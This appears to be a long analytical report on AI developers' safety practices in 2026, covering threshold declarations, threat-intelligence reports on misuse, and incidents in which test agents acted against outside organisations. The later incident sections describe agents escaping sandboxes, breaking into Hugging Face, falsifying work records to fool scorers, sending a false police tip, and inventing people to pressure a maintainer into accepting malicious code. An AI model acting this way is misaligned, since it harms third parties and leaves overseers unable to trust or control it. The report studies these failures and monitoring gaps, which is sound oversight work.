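Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, four months before OpenAI restricted a model for the same reason. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of its most capable hacking model to more people. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the two companies' restricted releases.

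Anthropic restricted Mythos at its own discretion. Its policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so its written rules didn't require the restriction.

Anthropic held back Mythos for about two months without a trigger, so OpenAI might have restricted Astra without one too, which weakens the case for triggers a little. But a discretionary restriction gives outsiders no rule to check it against, and the company can lift it without explaining what has changed. The Mythos decision was also about who could use a finished model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would have slowed the training of the next one.

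### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It did so in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

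Anthropic had changed the filing twice in about two weeks. The original of October 26 warned that the company might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2 Anthropic added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 10 version, it said that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded the threshold.

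The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the company relied on the word "expect". The pace must be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. A single model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

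A trigger based on expectation can give a company more time to respond. A benchmark can't show that research has sped up until the faster research has produced a model, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. The November filing acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators.

A trigger based on expectation is also much harder to check. When OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, the model already existed and other people could test it. An outside evaluator can also examine data on past progress, as METR did when it found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Forecasts for future models were among the evidence that Anthropic made METR leave out.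 If Anthropic published a date and a probability, outsiders could at least judge the forecast later.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November 2 version, points out that sceptics may also see the declaration as advertising. A claim that AI will soon speed up its own improvement could attract investors. But companies can be liable for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose the finding whether or not it helped to sell shares.

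### What the declaration required

At this threshold, Anthropic's policy is to run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, have AI search those logs for signs of trouble, and assess its models' alignment systematically. The company will also develop its own search for jailbreaks until that search finds more than paid outsiders do. It will publish its progress on these measures in Risk Reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

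Some of this work was already under way or complete. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6, almost three months early, the company reached its goal for finding jailbreaks, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. A good early warning should make this kind of head start possible, but the head start also means that the declaration added less new work than the list suggests.

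It is unclear whether Anthropic's policy now requires outside review. The policy makes review compulsory only for "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the research threshold. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met without naming any model that crosses it, so it could argue that the compulsory review doesn't apply yet, although the plan for the threshold itself includes outside review. Anthropic should clarify whether it does apply before its next Risk Report.

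Nothing in the plan requires a pause. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only in certain situations that depend on its rivals. In others, the company says it would strongly consider pausing. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the original filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that using AI to speed up AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The threshold therefore describes something Anthropic is trying to achieve, so a voluntary halt there is especially unlikely.

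In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. It had written on November 2 that it was considering a policy change to keep people in control of frontier development. It also said then that it did not plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight. Such a policy change would limit how the company does its research but would not necessarily slow it down.

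### How long a trigger has held anyone back

OpenAI restarted its largest run 21 days after the finding about Astra. The Hugging Face incident would have held up the run for some of that time anyway, so the trigger alone delayed it by between zero and three weeks. Even a full three-week halt would have been tolerable, because a rival whose effective compute grew 24-fold a year, the pace assumed earlier, would increase it by only about 20% in that time.

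These cases show that a trigger can interrupt the training of a model a company badly wants to sell. They are stronger evidence than the activations of 2025, which came only at release. Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative from its competitors, so even a short delay probably mattered to the company.

But OpenAI knew how to build the safeguards it was waiting for. It needed to isolate its systems, extend its monitoring and test the result, and the paused work resumed as engineers finished each part. A trigger is much harder to honor when nobody knows how to build the safeguard, because the developer can't tell its staff or investors when the pause will end. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it foresaw a delay of that kind.

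## Watching for misuse after release: developers' threat-intelligence reports

OpenAI held back Astra because of what the model might be able to do. Once a model is on sale, its developer also has to find out what people are doing with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look for criminals, spies and propagandists among their users, and publish threat-intelligence reports on some of the malicious uses they find and stop. These reports don't cover cases where a model oversteps without a malicious user.

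### From a flag to a published case

A case may start when a program that scans conversations flags signs of misuse, or when an investigator goes looking for them. Anthropic used both methods to find 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Other cases start outside the company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on the work of Mandiant, the Google business that organisations call in after they are hacked. Google can therefore learn of an attack from its victims as well as from the use of its Gemini models.

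A single message seldom shows whether a user is malicious, because a criminal and a security tester may ask the same question. OpenAI (2025) therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging messages one at a time. Investigators also search for other accounts that the same people control, since a group with ten accounts can carry on after one is banned. Another company's reporting can help them connect these accounts, as Anthropic's did for one of the actors OpenAI described in October 2025.

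The company then bans the accounts and may warn the victims, other companies or the authorities. It may also adjust its filters. Publication comes last and is optional, so the public sees only the cases that a company noticed, understood and chose to describe.

### Three series of reports

OpenAI began publishing these reports in early 2024. Its first on covert influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), appeared on May 30. OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and The Decoder reported that none of the first group scored above 2. In February 2026, the company was still collecting several cases into one long report, but it has since also published shorter reports on individual campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on August 25, covers accounts that promoted a self-described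 "expert community" based in Israel.

Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

Google's group published an analysis in January 2025 and updated it in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. The May update describes the first time the group had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that early discovery may have prevented this. In the espionage, propaganda and extortion cases below, the companies stepped in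 after some of the harm had happened.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

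Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran before detection. The attackers had deceived Claude about their purpose, which let them avoid detection long enough to get started, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. By then they had taken data from some victims, and Anthropic saw evidence that they had passed their continuing access to other teams. Banning their Claude accounts could not remove them from systems they had already entered, so it was important that Anthropic also notified the affected organisations.

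Anthropic spent ten days working out the full extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. But in the company's examples, Claude took only one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. At that pace, an attacker can finish with the first victim before staff act if confirming an alarm takes even a day, so this kind of monitoring probably protects later victims much better than early ones.

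Anthropic improved its classifiers afterwards and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier. It disclosed the campaign in November, about two months after detecting it.

### The Russian and Iranian influence operations

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported that the company had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 for impact and the Iranian campaign 4. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), these were the first campaigns in OpenAI's reports that the company considered high-impact.

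The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently had no idea who controlled it. They spread fakes meant to discredit Ukraine and influence local politics. An outlet in Ecuador reported on one false video in March. In May, the Bolivian government had to deny that it was about to cut off water to La Paz, as a fake recording had claimed. So the operation was having visible effects about seven months before OpenAI announced the bans.

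The operation reached furthest through Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators posed as an education authority and tricked some schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one of the events, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

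The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) dates the earliest article to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. The operators had therefore been publishing articles for about 15 months when OpenAI exposed the campaign. OpenAI may have noticed it earlier, and the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. Some of the outlets had large audiences, but the operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

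It is hard to say how much of this harm AI caused. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. The reports let OpenAI see an operation that took place largely on other companies' platforms and in Peruvian schools. If the operators had written the reports themselves, OpenAI might have seen only a few fakes. The operators also took credit in the reports for events they hadn't caused, so investigators had to compare the reports with public records.

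Linvill thought AI contributed more to the Iranian campaign, because it made the articles read well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. But OpenAI's scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

### Data theft and extortion

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a payment. Another affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company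 and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

An attacker used a key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks, the clearest figure for how long such misuse lasted. A key is the credential that lets a customer's software use an AI model. The stolen key probably made detection harder because the requests would have seemed to come from a legitimate business.

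Some of the thefts took only hours from first access to the bulk copying of data, leaving only a few hours to stop them. If Anthropic needs weeks to notice a stolen key, it can stop the attacker's later crimes but not the first ones. Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" the activity in every case in the report, but in these cases it cut short a crime already under way.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The victims included five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 others were injured.

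OpenAI had found the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. Its automated systems flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. The Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had named the suspect, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

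OpenAI therefore had a warning sign about eight months before the attack, and its staff had recognised what kind of danger it might indicate, but the company's response failed. A ban works reasonably well when the model is the tool, as in an influence campaign, but it did nothing about the danger this person posed. OpenAI also lost track of the attacker once she had a new account that it hadn't connected to the old one.

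The threshold required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as Seek Your Sounds quotes it. An attack that is eight months away will rarely look imminent, so the rule tended to exclude early warnings, which leave the most time to act.

OpenAI had a reason for caution, since an unexpected visit from the police can be distressing. Most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose that one in 1,000 flagged accounts belongs to a future attacker, and that reviewers refer 90% of those accounts to the police and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 flagged accounts, they would refer 90 future attackers and 999 other people, so about one referral in 12 would be right. Many people would accept 11 needless visits for each visit to a future attacker, but they might not accept 1,000. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell which ratio is closer to the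 real one.

OpenAI didn't mention the account even when it met provincial officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged beforehand. It asked them for a contact at the RCMP the day after the meeting. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* quotes the company as saying it would now refer the account to the police. Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings.

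Outsiders still can't judge whether the rule was wrong or the staff misapplied it. The difference matters because a new threshold corrects a bad rule but may not help if the staff misread the evidence they had. At the start of September, people who had witnessed the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits, and the province's premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, British Columbia sued the company for failing to notify the authorities. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). By October 30, OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler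 Ridge shooting*, 2026).

### Why a rising number of cases proves little

The number of cases a company reports depends on how much misuse there is, how much of it the company finds, and how much of that it publishes. Suppose a company publishes everything it finds and reports 20 malicious operations one year and 40 the next. Any of these could have happened:

| | Actual operations | Share found | Reported cases |
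|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, if misuse doubled | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second year, if detection improved | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Second year, if misuse fell but detection improved more | 80 | 50% | 40 |

The reports don't contain the two middle columns. The rise in OpenAI's impact ratings, from at most 2 in the first influence report to 5 in October 2026, is weak evidence for the same reason. Propagandists may have become more effective, or OpenAI may have become better at finding the effective ones. Some of the operation's success also came from old methods such as impersonation and hiring local staff.

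Anthropic's count of 832 banned accounts includes only the accounts it caught, and one group may use many of them. A ratio can mislead too. OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Unlike people checking a suspicious message, scammers have a reason to hide what they are doing. If OpenAI recognises every check but only half of the scams, a measured ratio of three to one means the true ratio is 1.5 to one.

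Companies could estimate how many operations they miss by using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose automated flags find 60 operations, outside tips reveal 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The flags caught half of the operations the tips revealed. If they also catch half of all operations, there are 120 in total, and the company has found only 75 of them. This assumes that the two methods are independent, but careless groups are probably more likely to show up on both lists, which would make the real total higher. Readers would still learn more from a rough estimate than from another set of selected cases.

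Anthropic found no malicious activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. It points out that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful hacking, and these may well explain the absence of cases. But the company's limits on who can use Mythos could also explain it, and so could careful criminals using a very capable model to avoid notice.

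### A company's view of its own platform

A company also decides how to describe the cases. Some readers suspect the reports are publicity, and The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". Anthropic didn't name the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign, so outsiders have little to check. OpenAI has a stake in some of the subjects it reports on. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes an AI-edited picture of a data centre that a probably inauthentic account had posted. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if the public associates opposition to them with foreign manipulation, though the account may still have been fake.

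Outsiders can confirm some of the claims. A Peruvian newspaper had covered one of the school events, and NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian journalists on a single site. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method that Anthropic later reported Russian spies using. Influence campaigns are the easiest to check because they have to appear in public. Most of the evidence of espionage and fraud is held by the victims, who may prefer to say nothing.

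No developer can see what happens on other companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that the company reported in October 2024 and had to ban again a year later. In the meantime, the operators also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, so there may be no company in a position to notice misuse. If ten groups switch from ChatGPT to such a model, OpenAI will find ten fewer cases even though the groups are still doing the same things.

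Google's approach partly overcomes this. A company that investigates break-ins can find evidence of AI use whichever model the attacker chose, but only in attacks that somebody noticed.

### What only real use reveals

Developers publish these reports voluntarily, and a company that published nothing would look safer than one that described its failures. Critics who cite a published case as proof that its developer is careless therefore give other developers a reason not to publish. It would be fairer to criticise a company for finding misuse late or responding badly than for reporting it.

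The reports also contain evidence that no test before release could have produced. A laboratory can measure whether a model is able to exploit a flaw, but it can't establish that spies will divide a campaign into tasks that each look harmless, or that propagandists will ask a chatbot to write to their boss. When Anthropic analysed its 832 banned accounts, it found that the most dangerous users now differed from the rest in how they organised AI systems to work together, rather than in technical skill. A test designed around technical skill alone would have missed this. Anthropic updated its classifiers to reflect the finding.

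Such findings can give other defenders some lead time. In November 2025, Anthropic warned that the methods of the espionage campaign would spread. By September 2026, it had seen every class of attacker it investigated use them, including lone individuals. Defenders who took the warning seriously had up to ten months to prepare. The methods spread despite the public warning, partly because anyone can now download software that does much of the same work.

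Finding misuse after the fact is most useful when people can repair the damage, for example by replacing stolen passwords or denying a false rumour. According to WDBO, Anthropic's latest report also describes research that could have led to biological weapons, and the company said it had blocked that work. If Anthropic had needed three weeks to notice the research, as it may have with the stolen key, it could have been too late to prevent the harm. For such dangers, developers depend much more on classifiers that block an answer before anyone reads it.

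## How soon real failures were noticed and traced in 2026

Threat-intelligence reports cover people who misuse a model. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against outside people and organisations with no malicious user involved. The three have published enough dates to show roughly how long each failure went unnoticed and how long it took to trace.

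### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report traces the attack on Hugging Face back to the spring. On May 8, during a training run, an agent tried and failed to get internet access, which it needed to complete its task. On May 12, another agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that OpenAI hadn't intended. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet without permission. Around that date, an internal team saw some of this access and saw an agent using the message board.

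On June 26, agents in a test of hacking ability gained administrator control of the same service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff identified the test responsible and saw that the agents were using a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity brought the service down late on July 4. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, reported them to the software's maker, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

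OpenAI had a rebuilt service running early on July 6, but the repair held for less than two days. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8 and started a new message board that day. They broke into an outside application on July 9 and into Hugging Face's own systems on July 11, and had downloaded private code by July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet suspect its own models, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

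OpenAI was somewhat lucky to make the connection that soon. The attack behind the July 19 alert targeted OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the break-in. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have traced the break-in without that alert.

### Why nobody connected the signs

The first sign came early enough, since OpenAI had 46 days between the sighting in late May and the break-in on July 11. A Washington Post story quoted by the AI Incident Database says that staff "didn't notice for weeks". By OpenAI's own account, some staff did notice, which is less flattering. Different people saw different parts of the problem in May, June and July. When OpenAI repaired the service on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, although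 on-call staff had identified the message board more than a week earlier.

OpenAI explains that the behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could take expertise from several teams. The company is now writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to stop a test.

The responders' diagnosis in July was also incomplete. They found and fixed a software flaw, but the agents still had a reason to look for another way out. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI's training records already contained evidence of a deeper cause, but nobody had looked for it. When the company later reviewed those records, it found that agents had increasingly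 probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

Better monitoring might have drawn attention to it. OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research work such as training runs and capability tests. The hacking tests also ran without the filters and protective instructions that customers' models have. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that few employees used and OpenAI never planned to release.

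OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would probably have been enough time, but the June 27 alert also reached the right people in time, and they let the test continue. The newer 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity may therefore matter more than the additional alerts.

### What the outside investigators found

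OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

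The two reports, published on August 26, differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. If OpenAI is right, keeping answers out of reach would remove much of the temptation, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, agents with impossible tasks would still have a reason to attack anything that might hold information about the scorer. When the reports came out, OpenAI had known for 37 days which models were responsible, and both teams could read the agents' reasoning, but they still partly disagreed about the cause.

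Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, so the two reports may be describing different copies of the records. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and apparently made little effort to deceive people. But investigators need the same kind of record to trace a failure, so a more successful method of falsifying it would make that harder.

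The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI also limited their work to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded both the company's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's word for what its staff knew in May and why they didn't act.

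METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to have access to the models and their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

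### Anthropic's search through old records

Anthropic found its most serious incidents by searching old transcripts. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during three hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

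That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these in August, while collecting material for METR, and discovered among them a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

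The second search is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of it. A search that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The known cases may also have influenced what Anthropic looked for, which would make them easier to find than unfamiliar failures.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers milder cases. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and didn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

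On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, a case the police have spoken about publicly. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police page about the murder. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

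Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip, including any time Anthropic spent investigating. The police had not known about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, where it was marked as spam and had never been sent to an investigator. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable".

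### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and July 28. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

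On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no resulting harm. It published its account on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

AISI was much quicker than the two companies, but the alert came from its general security monitoring. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. Such a system might have caught the agent up to three days earlier. AISI also acknowledges that agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and that they were stopped by vigilant people, with no technical barrier that would have reliably stopped them.

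AISI knew almost at once which model was responsible, but took longer to work out why it had misbehaved. An error in some of the instructions had led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. When AISI published its report, it still couldn't say to what extent the model had believed that it was in a fictional test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

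### The delays compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's police tip | AISI's test of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | May 8, in training | July 18 | July 25 |
| Noticed by | OpenAI staff saw early signs around May 26; Hugging Face found the break-in | Anthropic | AISI's security team on July 28; the maintainer refused the code |
| Traced to the model | July 20 | By October 7 | July 28 |
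| Disclosed | July 21 | October 9 | August 4 |
| Harm | Break-in; theft of credentials and private code | False tip, caught as spam | None found |
| From first sign to tracing | 73 days | At most 81 days | 3 days |
| From first outside action in the incident to tracing | 11 days (from July 9) | At most 81 days | 3 days |
| From first outside action in the incident to disclosure | 12 days | 83 days | 10 days |

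OpenAI's staff saw the signs but misjudged them, so the problem was mainly attribution and response. At Anthropic, the tip may have gone unseen for weeks because one web form is hard to spot among millions of records. AISI's staff responded well to the alert, but it came late.

The least conspicuous action also took the longest to discover, as one would expect if developers mostly notice failures that cause a disturbance. But with only three cases, this could be a coincidence, and any company will investigate a break-in more urgently than a false tip.

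### Whether people heeded the warnings

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. One of the outside investigators agrees, and writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this warning shot "might be the last one we get".

The harm was limited and all three organisations made substantial changes, most of them within weeks, which supports the optimistic view. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model by July 25, paused some other training, and extended its monitoring to research runs. Anthropic built a classifier that can block an agent's attempt to leave a test environment before it takes effect. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. AISI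 now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access. It has also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for cases it missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

OpenAI made its largest changes only after its models had harmed another company, which announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its models were involved. OpenAI's staff had already seen related behaviour in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but their responses didn't prevent the attack. OpenAI had also seen similar persistence in its long-horizon model. The inadequate responses to the three sightings probably had a shared cause. OpenAI's explanation suggests that nobody clearly had the job of putting the signs together. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

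The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence that warnings come before a catastrophe than that developers act on the first warnings.

The worst failures happened during safety tests. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of danger from products on sale. But the prototype had no outside users and no planned release, so neither iterative deployment nor a review before release could have given a warning.

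### If the harm had been fast or hidden

Suppose an agent released a program that copied itself, and the number of infected computers doubled every day. For every computer infected at the start, there would be 8 after AISI's three days and 2,048 after the 11 days in the OpenAI case. The program would run out of computers to infect long before 81 days had passed.

OpenAI's response on July 19 shows more realistically how fast developers need to act. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule had applied and staff had followed it, they would have paused the test about two hours before the agents reached the secrets. OpenAI had reported all work with that family of models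 shut down by July 23, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29.

Even a 30-minute response is too slow to prevent harm that takes a single step. Claude submitted the false tip in moments and could have posted something dangerous just as quickly. Developers have to block such actions before they happen, as Anthropic's new classifier can do for attempts to leave a test.

The agents also did little to hide from people. OpenAI's agents overloaded a shared service and discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, and Mythos 5 posted its code on a public site. A model that worked quietly and kept its intentions out of its reasoning might leave investigators no evidence to start from. Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to find, even though Claude believed, or at least had been told, that it was in a simulation and so had little reason to hide.

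Any list of delays leaves out the failures that nobody has found. An average of Anthropic's delays calculated on July 30, from the three incidents it had just disclosed, would have left out the January incident.

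## Competitor clauses and promises that depend on rivals

After a developer detects a danger and traces its cause, it still has to decide how much to give up in response. Some scaling policies include a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards or promises depending on what its rivals do.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI announced its clause on April 15, 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. The company attached four conditions:

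- It will first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It will publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It will assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It will keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

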